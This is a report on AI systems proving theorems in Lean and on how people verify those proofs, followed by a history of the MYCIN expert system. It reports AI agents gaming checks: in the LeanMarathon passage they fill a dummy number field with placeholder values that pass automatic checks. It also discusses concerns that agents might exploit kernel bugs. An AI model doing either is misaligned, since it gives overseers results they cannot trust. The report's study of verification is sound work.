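This formula omits a setting that adjusts how strongly the network's probabilities count. Q is 1 when one step remains and gets smaller as the estimated number of steps grows. The second term is a bonus that leads the search to try tactics it has rarely chosen but to which the network gives a high probability. π is the probability that the network gives to the tactic, N(s) is the number of choices the search has made at this state, N(s, a) is the number of times it chose this tactic, and c(s) sets the size of the bonus.

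The network first learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs. Further training required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on its successes, a process called reinforcement learning.

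On 50 representative IMO problems, the translator was right 60% of the time. Its errors hardly matter in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can prove or refute. Accuracy matters much more when someone wants the original question answered, as at the 2024 olympiad, where experts wrote the formal statements by hand.

For hard problems, AlphaProof trains again at test time on hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem that Gemini writes, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. It continues until it can prove the original or runs out of time. The table shows the effect of more computing, measured on Google's AI chips (TPUs). The Putnam is an undergraduate competition.

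| Average computing per problem | IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row takes 360,000 times as much computing as the first. These figures exclude about 80,000 chip-days for the original training and another 100,000 for translating the problems, which together equal almost 500 years on one chip.

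At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. It needed two to three days of extra training for each of the three, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked concepts, such as incircles, that AlphaProof would have needed to state many geometry questions. It solved the problem within 30 seconds. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

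The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On past olympiad problems, AlphaProof reached 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra with the most computing, but only 20% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest there, at 33%, and human experts spent the whole first day unable to formalise one of the 2024 combinatorics problems.

### Gold by two routes in 2025

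A year later Google DeepMind scored 35 points, enough for gold (He, 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50*). This time it used a general Gemini model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. An experimental general model from OpenAI reached the same score in the same way.

Other systems stayed with Lean. The Lean FRO's history of the language lists a gold for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed-Prover. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that Seed-Prover still came with a separate system for geometry.

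Olympiad results therefore no longer show that a model needs a checker to find difficult proofs. But an auditor has to read every line of a proof written in ordinary language, whereas with a Lean proof the kernel checks every step and the auditor only has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

### From competition problems to research papers

Research proofs are longer than olympiad proofs and depend on more definitions, so a system can lose track of what it set out to prove. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, built a system for translating whole papers into Lean. It divides the work among four kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

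- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes a skeleton in Lean, with every statement in place and "sorry" for every proof.
- The Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems with the intended statements. It can report a mismatch but cannot edit anything.
- A Worker proves one lemma whose prerequisites are complete. It cannot change the statement of that lemma.
- The Refiner repairs faulty statements and dependencies, using the paper as a guide.

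A fixed program checks every change before it enters the shared file, so no agent approves its own work. The system formalised seven theorems from two 2026 papers about problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. The three runs cost about $1,070 in total at OpenAI's list prices. Aristotle, working from the same inputs, left gaps in its formalisations of both papers after more than 40 hours on one and 24 on the other.

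The work exposed a gap in one of the papers. The proof assumed a lower bound for every term in a block of a sequence, although the case under discussion allowed one term to fall below it. A Worker flagged the step, and the Refiner repaired the argument by weakening a lemma. Other errors came from faulty translations of sound papers. For example, Lean defines the sum of a divergent series of real numbers as 0, so one formal bound held trivially for divergent series until the Refiner required the series to converge.

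LeanMarathon failed to formalise OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The disproof relies on number theory that Mathlib mostly lacked. The agents defined a dummy record, called it a number field and filled it with placeholder values. This passed the automatic checks but proved nothing about actual number fields, and the run stalled when later steps needed their properties. In July 2026, according to the Lean FRO, a public competition for hard formalisations received a 1.2-million-line proof of the result, produced by people and AI together.

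AI systems have also found new theorems using Lean. In AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, language-model agents edit proof sketches and pass smaller goals to AlphaProof. Zhang and colleagues report that the full system resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. In August 2026, OpenAI announced progress on ten research problems and supplied Lean files to certify it.

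### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth flow must stay smooth. OpenAI proved that it need not, because the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI wrote the whole result in the language of Lean, a proof checker.

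Credit for the idea is disputed. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about related progress he had made with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Their work built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it and says the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The Lean proof records which statements follow from which, so it does not help establish where the approach came from.

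Lean did affect how both sides published. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the following day, observes that researchers now use Lean proofs as time-stamps to claim theorems before they have written explanations of them. Buckmaster said the three results made public had Lean-verified proofs, and held back a fourth because its check had not finished. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up with no outside force, along with a computer-checkable version, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude and checked in Lean, appeared the same day.

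### Guessing what would prove the goal

The logical definition of abduction also describes part of the search for a proof. The goal takes the place of the observation, and the prover looks for a lemma or construction that, together with the premises and known theorems, would entail the goal. The midpoint D in the triangle example is such a construction.

A mathematician can remove an assumption by proving it, whereas a diagnosis of flu remains an assumption until somebody tests the patient. A prover that guesses a lemma can go on to prove it, and one that adds a midpoint needs only the fact that every line segment has one. The finished proof therefore doesn't rest on any unproved guess.

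To guide its guesses about what to construct, AlphaGeometry2 gives its language model the facts that the engine can derive from the premises, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and other facts that merely hold in the diagram. The second group may suggest what to aim for, but it is not evidence for the goal, since a false statement can have true consequences. The engine therefore still has to derive everything from the premises.

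Hypothesis generation and selection were separate stages at the 2024 olympiad. Some problems ask for all the numbers or functions with a certain property, so a contestant has to find the answer before proving it. Gemini suggested 500 candidates for each such problem, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. Only a full proof could show that a surviving candidate was right.

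Guessing lemmas without guidance can also fail. In an earlier version of LeanMarathon, the Refiner had no access to the original paper, and when a proof got stuck, it invented supporting lemmas that had no counterpart in the paper. After about twelve days, the file had 12,910 lines and 26 gaps, and none of the four target theorems was complete. Zhang and colleagues then gave the Refiner the paper and stopped Workers from abandoning proofs because of their length. The new version completed all four theorems in about three days.

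AI has had less success proposing conjectures of its own. Yang-Hui He and colleagues set a standard called the Birch Test, which requires an AI system to automatically produce a conjecture that people can understand and that experts find interesting enough to work on. He knows of no major conjecture that passes. The closest may be "murmurations", an unexpected pattern in data about elliptic curves that he helped discover with AI, though people closely steered the work. So far, the guesses that succeeded have mostly served goals that people set.

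### Scale, design and the referee

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is the most promising path to trustworthy AI, and they reject the view that "scaling is all you need". AlphaGeometry fits their argument well because its network only proposed constructions, while its symbolic engine made every deduction. *Newclid* (2024), which presents a replacement for AlphaGeometry, treats the engine as more important than the network.

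In He's account, general language models deserve more credit and have "swallowed" the other approaches to AI in mathematics. Lean acts as an "incorruptible referee" and supplies rewards for training. He attributes the recent progress to external tools and training on results that a program can verify, as well as to scale.

The two accounts differ partly because they define "neuro-symbolic" differently. Under the wide definition that Chiatti and colleagues use, any language model that calls Lean is neuro-symbolic, so almost every machine-checked result counts in favour of neuro-symbolic AI. It is more useful to ask whether the symbolic part helps to find proofs or only confirms them.

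For geometry up to early 2025, pairing a neural network with a proof checker clearly helped to find proofs. OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 problems on which AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. Within AlphaGeometry2, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters performed no better than smaller ones, and translating all the training data into English made no difference to the results. AlphaProof needed both scale and checking, because its enormous computing budget was useful only while the network could learn from Lean which attempts had worked.

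The evidence since then favours general models for finding proofs. Besides the 2025 olympiad, He cites the hardest standard tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with exact numerical answers. The best scores on that tier rose from nearly zero in April 2025 to about 90% by the summer of 2026. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that even some provers built for Lean now rely on the model's own reasoning instead of an explicit search.

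Finding more proofs has made confirming them more important. In a survey of Erdős problems that Google DeepMind ran with a Gemini system, people marked 200 candidate solutions as correct or incorrect, and only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems without formalising all of them. By one account, there is general agreement that the papers range from work at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to claims that are wrong.

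Comparisons between released systems cannot show how much the pairing with a proof checker contributes, because the systems also differ in their models, training data and amount of computing. A better experiment would train copies of one model with the same amount of computing, rewarding some when Lean accepts their proofs and others according to grades from people or language models. Each copy would attempt new problems with and without Lean, and would also attempt geometry problems with an engine that makes deductions itself. Independent graders would count the correct proofs and, separately, the wrong proofs that the model presented as correct.

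Researchers would need to repeat this with models of several sizes. If Lean helps less in finding proofs as models grow, the success is mostly due to scale, but if it keeps helping, especially on long proofs, the success is mostly due to the neuro-symbolic design. The number of wrong proofs might follow a different pattern, as in the software-verification study described earlier, where even the largest model's suggestions still needed proof.

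## What does a computer-checked proof establish, and what must a person still check?

A proof that Lean accepts establishes that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. A person must still check whether the statement means what its author intended and whether the checking software worked. Both questions arose on an unusual scale on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

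A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. They applied four criteria, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on 12 November in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement is right.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
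4. The proof is valid.

Programs can do most of the last three checks, but the first needs someone who understands the mathematics. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, meaning the code might mislead them or exploit a bug.

### Is the formal statement right?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version that is wrong. With the letters changed, it is:

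```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because Lean allows users to write false statements, but an attempted proof of it would fail to compile.

A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous than a false statement like this one, which comes to light when nobody can prove it. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a misstatement in a theorem about sequences of random quantities, such as a gambler's winnings in each round of a fair game. Fairness means that the next round's winnings average zero, given everything known so far. The formal version mistakenly also required those winnings to be known before the round. A known amount that averages zero is zero, so the theorem covered only games in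 which nobody wins or loses anything.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the community did not have to trust Alpöge's wording. Mathlib already contained a statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation, it concerns every complex number s:

If ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. The function has well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis excludes. This time the natural numbers should include 0, because n = 0 gives the zero at −2.

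According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, a reader who wants to check the claim needs to read only two short files. One defines four further statements, including the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. The other proves these four and the Riemann Hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 modules (files of Lean code).

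听雨 (2026) reports in *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT later tested the statement in another way. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the Riemann hypothesis implies a precise limit on the error in a formula for estimating the distribution of primes. Sutherland proved in Lean that the formal hypothesis and Schoenfeld's limit imply each other. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, that equivalence would probably have failed.

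Many theorems have no vetted statement to compare with. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The list has several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, and the formal statement must define them all. Its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions the statement depends on, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

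Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If Tau Ceti defined a sporadic group wrongly, the list would probably omit a real group, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But this argument doesn't cover every mistake. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, the theorem would be easier to prove and would establish less. Some open problems need even more preparation. One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

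Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. The papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code for about 290 theorems. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume so. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Computer checking would still have helped elsewhere in the release, where three papers without Lean code were retracted after OpenAI's mathematicians or others found a sign error.

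### Measuring misstatements

Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, together with the informal mathematics that each should express. They judged 110 of them to be misstatements. They had looked for statements that project members later repaired, so this proportion is not an error rate for Lean projects in general. The most common fault, in 48 of the 110, concerned the conditions under which a theorem applies. Another 30 had a wrong formula or quantity.

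They then asked six AI models to find the faults. The most accurate, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right in 82.7% of cases. Its results depended on how much analysis the prompt requested:

| Prompt | Misstatements caught | False alarms on correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 89 of 110 | 12 of 86 |
| Structured analysis | 101 of 109 | 39 of 85 |

The longer prompt misses fewer misstatements, so it suits a project in which people review every alarm. But false alarms would take up a much larger share of the reviewers' time in a project with fewer misstatements. If 100 of 1,000 statements were wrong, a model with the short prompt's error rates would catch about 81 of them and raise about 126 false alarms.

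A correct verdict can also come with a wrong reason. With the longer prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly flagged 101 misstatements, and a second model rated its explanations for 92 of them as consistent with the reference. In one of the other nine, the source required a number system with subtraction, but the Lean version did not. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the Lean version for a different reason and wrongly described the missing requirement as harmless. A simple counterexample to that claim is a system with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 1 and nothing can be added to 1 to get 0.

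If a trusted formal statement already exists, a program can compare a new one with it by trying to prove that each implies the other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test accepts pairs of statements that don't mean the same thing. For example, Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational. A program can prove "if 5 is prime, then √2 is irrational" by ignoring the first half and proving the second, and it can prove the reverse in the same way. The two statements then count as equivalent, although they are unrelated. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs, so the test becomes less reliable as AI improves.

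On 100 pairs of non-equivalent statements chosen to expose such problems, an earlier automatic test called BEq+ accepted 54. A language model asked only for proofs that compile proved both directions for about two in five non-equivalent pairs. Li and colleagues instead allow only steps that rephrase, specialise or weaken a statement, such as rewriting it with an equation from the library, and they require a chain of these steps in each direction. Their audit of model-written proofs accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and 81.1% of 407 equivalent ones. On a more ordinary test set, their search program was only slightly better than BEq+, with 100% of its acceptances correct, compared with 95.8% for BEq+. If the trusted statement contains a mistake, a new statement that copies the mistake will still pass.

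### Does the code compile?

Compiling a proof used to be routine, but AI-written proofs can be too large for an ordinary computer to compile. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took AI 11 days.

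Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof. Because unknown code could in theory delete files, Buzzard ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof before seeing it compile. It compiled after Anthropic lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists all 175,187 modules as compiling without errors. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out a tampered library. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the proof and produced the same export, a file containing the whole proof in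 raw form.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A file can compile even if a theorem in it doesn't mean what its name suggests. Suppose someone defined a function called "riemannZeta" that always equals 1. This function has no zeros, so the statement "all its zeros have real part 1/2" would be trivially true, but it would look just like the Riemann hypothesis.

To rule this out, the community wrote the hypothesis in a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and leaves the proof blank. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the one in the challenge file. They compare the definitions behind the names, so a substituted zeta function would not match. Sutherland reports that con-leche's comparison confirmed all five theorems.

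The code could also assume what it should prove. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any gap marked "sorry". For the five theorems it lists only Lean's three standard axioms:

- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Choice:** it is possible to pick an element from any collection that has one.
- **Quotient soundness:** when a user groups related objects together, the members of a group count as equal.

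Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses the same three axioms. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that gives some reassurance about the underlying logic. Werner showed how to translate a version of that logic into standard set theory with additional axioms about very large sets.

### Is the proof valid?

The remaining risk is that the kernel accepts an invalid step. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained such a step. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel omitted a check on part of a complicated kind of definition. The missing check made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

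de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts that developers posted a fix an hour after the formal report. The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The version of nanoda involved was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. The false proof therefore needed two separate bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

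Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Those mistakes were found by a deliberate search, so they show that a second checker can catch kernel errors, but not how often it would catch one in a proof that someone submitted.

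Several people worried that AI agents would look for such bugs to avoid doing a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an agent do this unless asked to. But AI had become very good at finding the bugs, and he concluded that Lean needed checkers that are themselves proved correct.

Breitner's first checker justified each of its own steps in set theory, but it was too slow. His second, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every run. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, which a contradiction cannot have. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer computing steps than the official kernel.

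This guarantee in turn assumes that set theory is consistent and that the official Lean kernel, whose reliability was in doubt, correctly checked con-leche's correctness proof. Exploiting that circularity would require a kernel bug that also affected this particular proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have faults, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well.

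The Riemann proof was a demanding test for all these programs. The checks ran on the raw export, about 62 gigabytes in size, or on the compiled files, and had these results:

| Checker | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, run again separately | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Independent checker in Rust | Accepted the proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Checker in Lean, modelled on the official kernel | Accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
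| con-leche | Checker with a correctness proof | Accepted the proof in just over three minutes |
| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted the proof |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland distinguishes this from a rejection, and a newer version of con-leche handled that kind of definition.

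On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein, who had already checked the original, compiled all 794 modules of the new version and ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Anyone with Mathlib already installed can build it in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer. Many more people can check the rewrite than the original, but it is based on the original, so it isn't an independent second proof.

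Some projects are already larger than the original Riemann proof. De Moura mentions one with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with more than a billion. He concedes that the current way of exporting and rechecking proofs will not work at that size.

### The Lean proof and the written argument

When a paper comes with a Lean proof, its theorem may be certain even though its written argument contains errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use the example that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the result compiled, so Lean confirmed the claim without checking the faulty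 proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Another bound has a different formula and proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the mismatches do not affect the theorem that Lean checked, but they mean that the paper needs ordinary peer review. They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguity is harder in general than any problem a program can solve. This is a worst-case result, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

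Lean is designed to treat all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, as *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains. For example, Euclid proved that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides by assuming that one of those sides is longer than the other and deriving a contradiction. A short Lean proof can instead compare the triangle with its mirror image. Both proofs are valid, but an error in Euclid's argument would not affect the Lean proof.

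Mao and colleagues built Pistis, a system that formalizes a written proof while keeping to its original argument. It divides the proof into single assertions, translates each into a formal step, and preserves their order and citations. Human experts check the division and the translations, and Lean checks the steps. Applied to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, Pistis exposed at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the English translation. An ordinary prover would have filled those gaps without reporting them. An auditor can always rely on a Lean proof as a record of what the kernel checked, but making it follow the author's argument takes separate work.

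### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

The Riemann proof came without a paper, which ruled out any mismatch between a paper and the formal proof but also left the argument unexplained. Jay notes that only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments. Alpöge calls the argument "incredibly long" and intends to work on understanding it and explaining it to others. The mathematician William Thurston, whom Mao and colleagues quote, held that mathematics succeeds by helping people think more clearly, not by producing more theorems.

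According to Torres, Terence Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The result on the Euler equations had a readable proof, the one on Navier–Stokes had a readable but incomplete account, and the one on the Riemann hypothesis had only Lean code. A readable proof can still be wrong. On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

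Mathematicians began studying Alpöge's argument as soon as the code was public. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components built around one difficult estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. A separate Lean check confirmed that the estimate implies the hypothesis, so readers can concentrate on the estimate. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the problem to 13 assumptions in traditional mathematical language. The guide doesn't prove these assumptions, and it relies on the Lean code for some of its inputs.

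Shorter code helps only up to a point. Sernau's team also released a more readable version with comments and a guide. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, measured it at about 478,000 lines in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026). Over the next two days, contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the number of definitions and theorems that the result depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks further progress needs new mathematical ideas, not just more tidying.

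Number theorists can already rely on the Riemann hypothesis to prove other results. Alpöge expects the method to settle a still more general version, the extended Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who wants to adapt the method without depending on an AI system will first have to understand why the estimate holds.

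## How well did rule-based and abductive diagnosis programs work before neural networks?

In small tests, the best medical programs of the 1970s and early 1980s performed nearly as well as specialists, and one scored slightly higher than them. Hospitals hardly used these programs. The programs had no neural network, so a person could read every rule, but the rules came from physicians' judgement and had a weaker basis than Lean's axioms.

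### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, suggested which organisms might be causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. One rule, slightly simplified, is that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strong evidence (weight 0.8) that it belongs to the class Enterobacteriaceae.

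MYCIN used backward chaining. It started from the goal of identifying the organism and checked each rule's conditions by applying other rules or asking the physician.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the conditions of a rule were themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive values X and Y, it combined them as

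X + Y(1 − X).

For example, rules with values of 0.4 and 0.5 combine to give 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, because the second rule adds half of the 0.6 that separates the first rule's value from 1.

MYCIN at first subtracted the evidence against a hypothesis from the evidence for it, so one opposing rule could cancel several supporting ones. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the method's history, gives an example in which eight or nine rules raise the support for a hypothesis to 0.999 and one rule gives 0.8 against it. The difference is 0.199, and MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown. In about 1977 the developers began dividing the difference by one minus the smaller of the two values, which gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

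Certainty factors are not probabilities, though they resemble them. Ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to 0.89, even if they all reflect the same fact. Some factors also took into account how harmful a mistake would be. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so an auditor could not check the rule's factor against infection statistics alone.

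Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, analysed the method's assumptions and limits. These mattered less for MYCIN than they might have elsewhere, because it recommended treatment for a group of likely organisms and did not have to name the single best diagnosis. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with every certainty factor rounded to the nearest 0.2, and the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment changed in only three, because one drug often works against many organisms.

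### What WHY and HOW could show

A physician could question MYCIN during a consultation by typing WHY or HOW. In a dialogue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), the physician types WHY when prompted for whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN then prints the rule it is testing and the conditions it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection also began outside the hospital, the organism is probably one of the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again shows the next higher goal, which is to identify the organism.

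The HOW command worked in the other direction, showing where a finding came from. If a physician asked about the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cited the rule that led to its conclusion. If the physician asked about the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered. To support these commands, the program recorded its goals, the rules it tried for each, and the condition that made a rule fail, so it could also explain why it had not used a rule.

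This trace was faithful, but Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that it left out the reasons behind the rules. This became obvious when Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the knowledge base did not include that reason. A physician needs to know it to weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection that no other available drug would treat, and so judge whether an exception makes sense.

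The order of a rule's conditions also reflected decisions that MYCIN did not record. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and included the age condition so that the program would not ask about alcoholism in children. MYCIN could not give a medical reason for investigating one possible cause before another either, because it tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them.

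Adding the reasons would have been difficult. Physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. A causal explanation can also go on indefinitely, and the one for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey describes a program that related 40 rules about bacterial meningitis to the general course of an infection. Its explanation for why alcoholism pointed to one bacterium was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. A decade later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, concluded that such explanations help later readers to understand why someone wrote a rule and to improve it, but do not prove the rule correct.

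### The blinded test on meningitis

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected the cases from hospital records, making sure they included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism.

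MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
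|---|---|---|---|
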